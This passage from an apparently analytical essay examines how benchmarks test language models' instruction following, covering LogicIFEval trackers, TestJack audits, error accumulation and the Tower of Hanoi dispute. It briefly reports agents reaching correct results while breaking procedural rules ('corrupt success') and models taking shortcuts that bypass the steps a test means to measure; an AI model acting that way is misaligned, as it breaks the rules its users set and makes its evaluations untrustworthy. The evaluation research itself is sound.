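| Attempts per task | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 32.4 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 26.4 |

Not all of these are misreadings. LiveCodeBench contains hard competition problems, and making its descriptions less complete hardly changed the rate. Models probably got many of those problems wrong in the same way because the problems were hard. MBPP's exercises are simple, and defective descriptions raised the rate as much as fivefold, so a shared misreading is a more plausible explanation there.

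Richter and Papadakis also give a formula for how many attempts are needed. If *k* independent attempts all behave the same way, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next attempt behaves differently is at most:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>

For ten attempts, this is 26%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 attempts, which they estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the result would only show that this model has one interpretation, and other readers might have a different one.

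Letting the model ask for clarification doesn't solve the problem. Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1-mini ask questions whenever its programs disagreed, and another model that had access to the intended behaviour answered them. On the ambiguous MBPP descriptions, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. By the end, it had settled on a single wrong answer for 48.7% of the tasks. The model asked only about differences it had noticed among its own programs, and those differences could be trivial if all the programs shared a more basic misunderstanding.

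A derived instruction is easier to check because the program's output is available for comparison. If ten solvers all give the same answer and the program gives another, the text may well describe a different function. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task to change how a scrolling log behaves and add a flag called `is_following_end`. The text doesn't make clear whether the flag should be true for an empty log with automatic scrolling turned off, since the view is at the end of the log but won't follow new entries. The reference program returned false, and all 30 solutions they audited returned true.

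This is one of the 29 DeepSWE tasks from the previous section, where Yao and colleagues blame the text because most models missed the same unstated requirement. That reasoning is sensible, but it could lead them to blame the text for a mistake that most models happen to share. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Richter and Papadakis.

The text may be unclear even when the solvers agree with the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks on its first attempt, although each description had been rewritten to allow more than one interpretation. It may have chosen the most natural reading, or remembered the exercises from its training data. The risk is greater when the same model writes the text and solves the task, as with o4-mini in LogicIFEval, because it may fill a gap in the text the same way both times. A group of different models and some people would provide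 better evidence.

### Tests written from the text

TestJack, Yao and colleagues' auditing tool, keeps two jobs separate so that its tests don't penalise choices that the text leaves open. The text determines what to test, and the reference program confirms that the test's expected result is right. For each solution that passed a benchmark's own tests, TestJack does the following:

1. An audit agent breaks the text into separate requirements and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
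2. It examines the solution for requirements that the code may violate.
3. It writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference program must pass the test and the solution must fail it.
4. A reviewer agent judges each test from the text, without using the reference program to infer requirements. It rejects any test of behaviour that the text doesn't request.

A solution is refuted if it fails at least one of the remaining tests. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. This lowered the share of all attempts counted as successful from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refutation rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing solutions to audit. The next highest rate was 43.5%, on DeepSWE.

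One refuted solution was for a task to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album. The task's text explicitly required a new database column to store the files' locations. The benchmark's tests checked only that the program collected the file names, so the solution passed without creating the column. TestJack's test set up a temporary database and looked for the column. The reference program passed this test and the solution failed.

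The third step protects solutions from tests with wrong expectations, and the fourth protects them from tests that merely favour the reference program. Neither is foolproof, since a language model decides what the text requires. Yao and colleagues also tried a shorter version, in which TestJack audits a few solutions to each task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest without judging each failure again. On three of the benchmarks, this version refuted 1,863 of 2,931 passing solutions, but the full audit had refuted only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unclear task descriptions, so a test can look fair for one solution but penalise another for a reasonable interpretation.

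The reviewer's question also works well for derived instructions. For each part of the reference output, someone can ask whether the instruction requires it. If it doesn't, the author can either add a sentence to the instruction or accept other answers.

TestJack discards any test that the reference program fails, so it can't detect an instruction that requires something the program doesn't do. Yao and colleagues assume that the tasks they audit don't have this problem, but it is one of the main things to look for in derived instructions. For example, a test based on the false definition of `max_heap_size` would expect 3 when *n* is 6. The program returns 2, so TestJack would discard the clearest evidence that the instruction is wrong. Anyone adapting the method should keep the tests that the reference program fails and have a person read them. Many will be bad tests, but some will point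 to a false sentence that a reviewer working from the code would miss.

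## What a correct output shows

Even if an instruction has passed every check and describes its program accurately, a model may give the right output without following it. The model may have taken a shortcut or guessed, or the test inputs may never have reached the step it gets wrong.

### Shortcuts

A function that starts a total at 0 and adds each whole number from 1 to *n* returns 55 for *n* = 10, after ten additions. A model that uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gets 55 without doing any of them. The formula is correct for every *n*, so adding more test inputs wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

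A state tracker can help, but only if the shortcut doesn't also supply its value. Counting the additions would be useless, since there are always *n*. Counting how often the total is even after an addition would be better. The totals are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55, so the count is 4, which the formula for the sum doesn't give. A model could still skip the additions by noticing that the even totals come in pairs, but finding that pattern is probably harder than adding up ten numbers.

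Such shortcuts let a model score well because it has memorised a lot of mathematics or competition problems, when the score is supposed to measure how well it carries out steps.

### Guesses

A function might go through a long list, doubling a total at every odd number and subtracting 7 at every even one, then return "yes" if the total is above 100 and "no" otherwise. Following these steps may take a lot of work, but there are only two possible answers. A coin flip has a 1/2 chance of being right on one input. The chance of being right on all three inputs, the minimum in LogicIFEval, is 1/8, and on all seven it is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

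These figures assume that both answers are equally likely. If the right answer is "yes" for 90% of inputs, a model that always answers "yes" will pass seven inputs 48% of the time. If the test includes both inputs where the right answer is "yes" and inputs where it is "no", a model that always gives the same answer will fail.

Having few possible outputs also hides honest mistakes. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) describes a measure of this from software testing, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. The higher the ratio, the more information the program discards. In one of the paper's examples, *x* can be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the result is 1 whenever *x* is 3, 4 or 5. If an earlier mistake turns a 3 into a 4, the result is still 1. Similarly, a model could make an arithmetic mistake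 at every number in the long list and still give the right answer, as long as its total is on the correct side of 100.

### Inputs that miss the difficult step

Suppose the instruction is: "Add up the numbers in the list. Whenever a number is the same as the one before it, set the total back to 0 before you add it." A model that adds the numbers without applying the second sentence will still get the correct answer of 8 for the list 4, 1, 3, but it will answer 9 instead of 5 for the list 4, 4, 1.

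If a tester draws lists of five numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, about 0.4% of them will have two equal neighbours. A set of seven lists then has about a 3% chance of including such a list, so a model that never resets its total gets full credit about 97% of the time.

Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that its tests execute. A tester can easily measure it for a derived instruction by running the function on each input and recording which branches it takes. Zhang and colleagues relied on their minimum of three test inputs per function, but all three can take the same branch. Their limit on tracker values may also have removed some of the inputs that exercised the loops most thoroughly. But the inputs came from programming competitions, whose organisers choose tests to catch faulty programs, so coverage may still be good.

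An input can reach the branch that contains a mistake and still produce the correct output. According to Abou Assi and colleagues, a bug shows up in the output only if the program reaches the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, and the wrong value affects the output. They illustrate this with a function that finds the median of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, in which one line picks *y* when it should pick *x*. Two of their six test inputs reach that line. One is 3, 3, 5, where the mistake makes no difference because *x* and *y* are equal. The other is 2, 1, 3, for which the function returns 1 instead of 2. A model that made the same mistake while following an English version of the function would get five of the six inputs right.

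In ordinary software, tests often pass even though a bug has produced a wrong value inside the program. Abou Assi and colleagues examined 395 real bugs in Java programs and found about 38 such tests for every test that failed. This is probably less common with derived instructions, because each one describes a single self-contained function and the grader compares everything the function returns. In the two programs where Abou Assi and colleagues checked where the wrong values disappeared, it was always after the program had left the faulty function.

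### Requiring every input to be right

LogicIFEval reduces lucky passes mainly by requiring the model to give the correct output for every test input. If the model gets each input right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it passes all *k* inputs with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Accuracy per input | Passes 3 inputs | Passes 7 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 47.8% |
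| 95% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

With seven inputs, the rule nearly eliminates passing by guessing, but it makes a fairly reliable model look unreliable. It also makes instructions with fewer inputs easier to pass, even if their steps are just as hard.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that misreads an instruction may get all seven inputs wrong, while one that occasionally slips in its arithmetic will scatter its errors across instructions. If a model gets 35 of 700 inputs wrong, across 100 instructions with seven inputs each, its accuracy is 95%. It passes 95 instructions if the errors all fall in the same five, but only 65 if each error falls in a different instruction. We therefore can't work out how often a model gets a single input right from the pass rate alone.

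### Right outputs with wrong trackers

Requiring a correct output for every input doesn't rule out a shortcut that always works. The trackers are meant to detect such shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues report separately how often models got the outputs right and how often they got the trackers right. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first three by subtraction.

| Result across all test inputs | GPT-4.1-mini, hard instructions | GPT-5, all instructions |
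|---|---|---|
| Outputs right | 71.22% | 93.43% |
| Trackers right | 49.64% | 89.44% |
| Both right | 41.73% | 84.98% |
| Outputs right, a tracker wrong | 29.5% | 8.5% |
| Trackers right, an output wrong | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| An output and a tracker wrong | 20.9% | 2.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini got all the outputs right for 99 of the 139 hard instructions, but it got at least one tracker wrong for 41 of those 99. GPT-5 got at least one tracker wrong for 36 of the 398 instructions for which it got all the outputs right.

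Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be reaching correct answers without strictly following the steps, or by a different route. One of their printed cases, from the union-find instruction, supports this. In that instruction, a helper routine follows a chain of numbers to its end, and a tracker counts how often the routine runs. At one point, number 1 leads to number 3, which is the end of the chain. The instruction requires the model to run the routine again on 3, but the model just returned 3. The output was unaffected, so the skipped step showed only in the tracker, where the model counted 12 runs instead of 13.

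The difference between outputs and trackers also grew with difficulty. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was about 4 percentage points on easy instructions and 22 on hard ones, as we would expect if models take more shortcuts when procedures get longer.

But a tracker is also an extra counting task, and a model can do every step and still miscount. In the printed case of the list-halving instruction, the model made every split, got the right output and correctly counted seven runs of the routine. It reported a depth of 5 instead of 3 because it counted the second half of each list as one level deeper than the first half. In a third case, the model gave the wrong value for `max_heap_size` because it followed the instruction's false description of that tracker. So the model skipped a step in only one of the three printed cases with a right output and a wrong tracker.

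Some of the difference may also arise because there are more tracker values to get wrong. An instruction can have up to three trackers, and most of the printed instructions have two. If there were two trackers, each as reliable as the output, and all errors were independent, GPT-4.1-mini would get both trackers right on every input for 0.7122², or 50.7%, of the hard instructions. The actual figure was 49.64%. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 87.3%, and it did slightly better than that. Errors in trackers and outputs are probably related, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that a difference of this size could arise without skipped steps.

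For 19 instructions, GPT-5 also got the trackers right but an output wrong. These errors could come from ordinary mistakes, but not from a shortcut to the output.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained, and the typical model could count reliably only up to about 50. Trackers should be easier than counting, because a model can write down the new value after each event. On tasks in the same study with a running value they could write down, three models succeeded at up to several times the length at which their counting failed.

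Counting could be harder while doing another task. Dai and Fan gave two models a second task. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67% of its usual value. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, but a control prompt of similar length had already lowered it to 91%, and the difference between 81% and 91% could be chance. The other tasks had no clear effect on the count. This is weak evidence that tracking interferes with the main task.

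A model that outputs a wrong count may still represent the correct one in its internal activity. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) found this in models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models that write out each update may not have this problem.

Giving models the same instructions with and without trackers would be an easy way to test how much the trackers interfere with the task they are meant to monitor. If they do interfere, outputs should be more accurate without them. Until someone runs this test, the 41 instructions aren't a reliable count of shortcuts. They aren't an upper limit either, since some shortcuts give the right tracker values, as with `rm` in the potion function.

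### Checking every intermediate value

A stricter test makes the model report every intermediate value, as PACIFIC does. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) similarly requires a complete, error-free record of each step in running a simple Python function. For the function that adds the numbers from 1 to 10, the model would have to give all ten running totals. It could still use the formula for each total, but that would be more work than adding.

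This also avoids having to guess what a model did from what it wrote. Panda and colleagues compared the number of steps in each response with the number in the procedure, and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered very early without writing out the steps. If such an answer is right, the response doesn't show how the model got it.

There is some evidence that a model can get much better at predicting a program's output while barely improving at predicting the order of its steps. For *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what programs return, and to work backwards from outputs to inputs, without rewarding it for intermediate steps. On a separate benchmark, its accuracy on outputs rose from 60.3% to 77.3%, but its accuracy on which line of code would run next rose only from 49.7% to 50.4%, though it may have been unfamiliar with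 that kind of question. Its accuracy on the values and types of variables partway through a program rose from 51.7% to 65.1%, so the training did teach it something about the steps.

Stronger models may rarely reach a correct output through flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict what LiveCodeBench programs return. Experts then read the models' explanations for their correct predictions, without knowing which model had written each one. They found flawed reasoning behind 43% to 55% of the correct answers from four small models, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The two large models may have seen these programs in training, and a model could give a sound explanation for an answer it remembers. Still, a correct output from a current model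 is probably much better evidence that it can work through the steps than one from a small, older model.

However, a correct result doesn't prove that an agent followed the rules, as the *CXBench* results showed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a right result reached by breaking the rules "corrupt success". In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score had at least one procedural violation. Some violations were minor. For example, in 128 of all 140 Claude runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. The rules forbade this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the outcome.

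Checking every value makes long records harder to pass, because they contain more opportunities for error. Suppose a procedure produces 40 intermediate values and a model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently. It will produce a perfect record for about 82% of inputs, but it will get all seven inputs perfect only about 25% of the time. Partial credit for each correct value would reduce this effect, though an early mistake would still lower the score substantially, as in PACIFIC.

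## What a wrong output shows

Models get wrong answers for several different reasons, even when the instruction is clear and the reference output is right. Premise 4 allows for only one, that the model didn't follow the instruction. A wrong output may still look more trustworthy than a right one, because a model can reach the right output by luck or by a shortcut.

Suppose the instruction is "Start with a total of 0 and add the numbers in the list one at a time. Whenever the total is more than 20, subtract 15." For the list 8, 9, 7, 6, 12, the total rises to 8, 17 and 24, drops to 9, rises to 15 and 27, and drops to 12, which is the right answer.

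| Problem | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the text | Adds up the whole list and subtracts 15 once at the end | 27 |
| Loses track of a value | Goes back to the old total of 17 after the third number | 20 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | Adds 8 and 9 and gets 16 | 11 |
| Runs out of length | Stops after the fourth number | None |
| Uses the wrong format | Writes "twelve" where the grader expects a numeral | Unreadable |

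None of the five responses gets credit, but only the model that misread the text attempted the wrong task. We wouldn't normally say that someone who adds up a bill wrongly has ignored a request to add it up. The model that wrote "twelve" fully followed the derived instruction but broke a separate formatting instruction that the tester had added.

### LogicIFEval's scores

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on LogicIFEval, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Reasoning here means the working a model writes before its answer. Fifteen of the 21 passed fewer than 60% of the instructions. The table gives some of the pass rates, in percent.

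| Model | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.85 | 74.10 | 84.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 81.69 | 51.08 | 69.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.65 | 41.73 | 58.92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without reasoning | 69.01 | 24.46 | 43.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 50.00 | 13.67 | 30.52 |
| GPT-4o | 38.73 | 5.04 | 20.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 19.72 | 2.88 | 8.92 |

These figures are out of date. Nobody appears to have published LogicIFEval scores for models released in 2026, which would probably do considerably better.

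Requiring every test input to be right also makes the models look less reliable than they are, as the previous section explained.

Claude 4 Sonnet gained 26 points from reasoning, and Qwen3-32B more than tripled its score. Zhang and colleagues looked at cases that Claude 4 Sonnet got right only with reasoning, and found that it had either reached the answer in its reasoning or written a detailed plan there. The models received the same texts with and without reasoning, so most of the gain probably came from carrying out the steps more carefully, although reasoning might also help a model make sense of unclear wording.

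A wrong answer is weaker evidence of a model's mistake when the model fails few instructions, because defective instructions may cause a larger share of its failures. Going by the sample that human experts checked, roughly 4 to 30 of the 426 instructions may be defective. GPT-4o failed 338 instructions, so defects can't explain much of its score. GPT-5 failed only 64, and defects could account for a substantial share of those. For a current model that fails 20 or 30, they might be the main cause.

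### Sorting the errors

Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into five types with the help of GPT-4.1:

- Control flow misexecution: the model goes through a loop the wrong number of times or takes the wrong branch.
- State tracking error: it loses a value or forgets to update one.
- Missing logic element: it leaves out a required step.
- Misordered execution: it does steps in the wrong order.
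- Instruction misinterpretation: it misunderstands what the text asks for.

Missing and misordered steps were uncommon, mostly under 10% of each model's errors. The three most common types were control flow errors, state tracking errors and misinterpretation. Control flow errors peaked at 53.5% of errors for Gemma-3-27B, and state tracking errors made up 38.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models mostly get the steps and their order right but make mistakes carrying them out.

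This is plausible, but the percentages are shaky. GPT-4.1 passed only 56.57% of the instructions, so it was often diagnosing mistakes on tasks it couldn't do. The types also overlap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that leaves a loop one round early has executed the loop incorrectly and omitted a step, perhaps because it misread the stopping condition.

The list also has gaps. It has no type for plain arithmetic slips, so GPT-4.1 presumably put them under another heading. It has none for responses cut off by the length limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also has none for faulty instructions, so GPT-4.1 had to attribute the error to the model even where the text supported the model's answer.

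### Arithmetic with little to misread

A benchmark can rule out misreading by using instructions that are almost impossible to misread. In the arithmetic benchmark from Panda and colleagues, every line has the same form, such as "S₆ = S₅ × S₃", and only the numbers and operations vary. As the first section described, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The wording of the longer procedures is no harder to understand, so something other than misreading must have caused the fall.

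Between 5 and 95 steps, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points. More than half of the extra failures were therefore missing answers rather than wrong numbers. A low length limit is probably not the reason, because Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and gave models more tokens if they reached the limit without a correct answer.

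Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones. Adding two older numbers is no harder than adding two recent ones, so the model seems to have lost track of which numbers to use among many similar ones.

Arithmetic can also cause wrong outputs. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures with only additions or subtractions than on those with only multiplications or divisions, which is unsurprising given the size of the numbers. Half of the multiplication results were above 6 × 10³¹, and the largest was about 10¹⁹⁰. Because the grader rounds only to three decimal places, a model would have to get at least 32 digits correct in half of the multiplication procedures. Python keeps only about 16 significant digits when the inputs are decimals, so even a model that multiplied perfectly could fail to match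 Python's result.

Division by zero can cause a different problem, because the program that Panda and colleagues publish for computing the reference outputs skips any step that produces an error. Its last value could then come from an earlier step, whereas a careful model would report that the result is undefined.

The prompt probably caused some failures as well. It has conflicting instructions to show every step and to output only the tagged answer, much like PACIFIC's prompt. It also uses 42 to illustrate the format, and in one printed example Olmo-3-7B output 42 when the correct answer was 8.

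On the same example, Mistral-7B answered 12, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 as its answer again. Panda and colleagues label this an incorrect execution of the steps, but every step is correct. A grader that reads only the tagged answer can't distinguish this response from one that got the first step wrong.

Graders can also check too much of a response. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one widely available version of IFEval applies its checks to a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. If the instruction is to use no commas, a single comma in the reasoning fails the response even when the final answer has none.

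Panda and colleagues didn't test any commercial frontier models. The best model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, got 60% right overall, while Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B got 2% or less. Models that fail nearly everything lower the average at every length, so the benchmark is better evidence about how models fail than about how long a procedure today's best models can follow.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

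In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this puzzle and three others, using a simulator to check each move. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at 7 or 8 disks. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

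The result that matters most for derived instructions came from a follow-up experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry out its steps. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places. Shojaee and colleagues found this notable because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one.

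Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault, partly because some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so with a limit of 64,000 tokens a model can write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Models sometimes deliberately stop even earlier, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

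Length can't explain most of the collapse, though. The solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens by the same estimate. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move for 8 disks typically came around move 40 of 255. If the model had just stopped early, its list of moves should be correct but incomplete.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

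Lawsen also correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original experiments included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure.

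Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those puzzles, and they point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onward, although three pairs take only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but had trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when the model has to find the solution itself.

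Derived instructions avoid this particular fault. Every test input has an answer, because somebody has run the program on it.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that they knew the method, or at least remembered the program, which is a standard programming exercise. But the program generates the 32,767 moves when it runs, so the models didn't have to make any of them.

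Most of this evidence fits the view that models know the method but make mistakes carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and warn against mistaking failures of execution for an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of reasoning, so they still consider these failures of reasoning. The disagreement matters less for testing instruction following, because on either view the model had clear instructions and didn't carry them out correctly.

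### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Sinha and colleagues treat steps as the previous section treated test inputs. With independent errors and no corrections, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy per step. The number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* is:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

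The model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps if *p* is 99%, and about 693 if *p* is 99.9%. Raising *p* by less than one percentage point therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same probability.

For the Tower of Hanoi, suppose a model gets 99.73% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
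| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

On a graph with disks along the bottom, this would look like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable on every move.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides some support. It gave models a rule for choosing which disk to move in a 10-disk puzzle. The model writes the move's number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position from the right tells it which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models didn't have to devise a solution, but their accuracy still collapsed as they had to list more moves. The drop was consistent with small random errors building up.

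But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, adding disks wouldn't make the first error come sooner.

Sinha and colleagues also found that errors become more likely as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or recalled knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no errors.

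To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Models did somewhat worse at turn 100 even when the history had no errors, so length also had an effect. One likely explanation for the rest is that models learn in training to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

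Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without writing out its working, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. This fits the large gains from reasoning on LogicIFEval and suggests that many of the wrong answers there came from losing track of the steps rather than misunderstanding the instructions.

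A tester can learn more about an error by collecting more than the final answer. In *LEAD* (2026), which also supplies the solution method, the model reports each move and the resulting position. If the move is wrong, the model misapplied the method. If the move is right but the position is wrong, it lost track of the disks.

Newer models have improved on some of the Apple puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently finds solutions close to the shortest possible in Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. But this improvement may only postpone failure until the tasks get longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5 Pro, reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply once the solution is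 too long for a model to keep track of.

### Letting a computer do the steps

If execution is the weak point, a model should do much better when a computer carries out the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of solving the same problems:

- Language: the model reasons in ordinary language and gives an answer.
- Simulated code: the model writes a program and works out by hand what it would return.
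- Executed code: a computer runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

The study tested six mostly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,113 problems from 40 types of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest route. Writing the method as code instead of language barely raised accuracy when the models simulated the code themselves, from 17.21% to 17.37%, but accuracy was 48.84% when a computer ran the code.

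The most useful comparison is between simulated and executed code, because both use the same program. In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and the model's simulation of it didn't. The reverse happened in 1.61%. So when a model had written a correct program, it could work out the result without running the program only about a third of the time.

Execution is only part of the problem, although Tong and colleagues conclude that it is the bottleneck. Simulated code failed in 82.6% of cases, and in about three-fifths of those failures the program also gave the wrong answer, so the model hadn't produced a working method. A derived instruction supplies the method, which removes much of that difficulty but leaves the execution errors.

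Some of the programs may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. Every model scored 0% with all three methods on a group of 68 problems that includes sorting tasks. At least one of these models could very likely write a program to sort a list, so the grader may have required answers in a form that the models didn't use.

Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on 350 problems. The percentages they report appear to leave out responses that the grader couldn't read, so the table also gives correct answers as a share of all 350.

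| Model and calculation | Language | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, as published | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4, out of 350 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as published | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, out of 350 | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

Running the code still helped GPT-5.4, but by much less than it helped the six weaker models. For Claude Opus 4.6, executed code is the best method if missing responses are excluded and the worst if they count as failures. Neither calculation is obviously right, since a missing response could mean that either the model or the grader failed.

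### Does working by hand test instruction following?

LogicIFEval forbids models from writing code or using tools. Zhang and colleagues defend this by pointing to instructions that people give in practice, such as "repeat asking the user for clarification until you fully understand the user's intent." This is a loop with a stopping condition, but no program can run it because someone has to judge whether the user's intent is clear, so a model has to keep track of the loop itself.

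The limits on test inputs probably helped prevent failures caused by laborious calculation, but they can't have completely separated calculation from instruction following. Reasoning added 26 points to Claude 4 Sonnet's score, which would be unlikely if the calculations were trivial.

An obvious objection is that a deployed model would run code. Every derived instruction describes a program, so a model with access to a computer should run that program rather than work through the steps itself. The example about asking for clarification is a good argument for testing loops that require judgement, but LogicIFEval has none, because all of its steps are calculations.

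Shojaee and colleagues faced the same objection about their puzzles. They compare it to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This defence is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it works less well for instruction following, where the person giving the instruction usually does want the answer. Someone who adds up a column of figures with a calculator has still followed the request to add it up, unless the request was to do it by hand.

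They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could write complex code. But models evidently can write code that they can't carry out themselves. Lawsen got models to write correct programs for a puzzle whose solution was far too long for them to write out. Tong and colleagues tested models that often wrote correct programs but couldn't work out what those programs would return.

Working by hand is still worth testing for tasks that mix calculation with judgement. An insurance agent may have to check several conditions, wait for a customer's reply, decide what the reply means and remember which checks are left. A model that loses its place in a list of numbers might also lose its place in this kind of conversation. But it may not, because a conversation has far fewer steps than many of these procedures and the agent can often look up what has already happened.

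For derived instructions, a fairer test would have the model both carry out the text by hand and write a program from it, as the fifth section suggested for finding faulty instructions. If only the program gives the right answer, the model understood the text but made a mistake in carrying it out.

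## Executed answers compared with grading by a language model

A language model can also grade answers to derived instructions, as LLM judges do for many other kinds of response. How hard the grading is depends mostly on whether the judge has the reference output.

### With and without the reference output

In the previous section's example, where a model keeps a total and sometimes subtracts 15, the program returns 12. A judge model that is given this number only has to match answers against it, accepting 12 and rejecting 20. It might do better than a plain comparison, because it would probably also accept "twelve".

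LLM judges are very good at comparing models' answers with known correct ones. When a judge did this for *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with 98.0% of its verdicts on questions with one right answer and 99.3% on questions with several.

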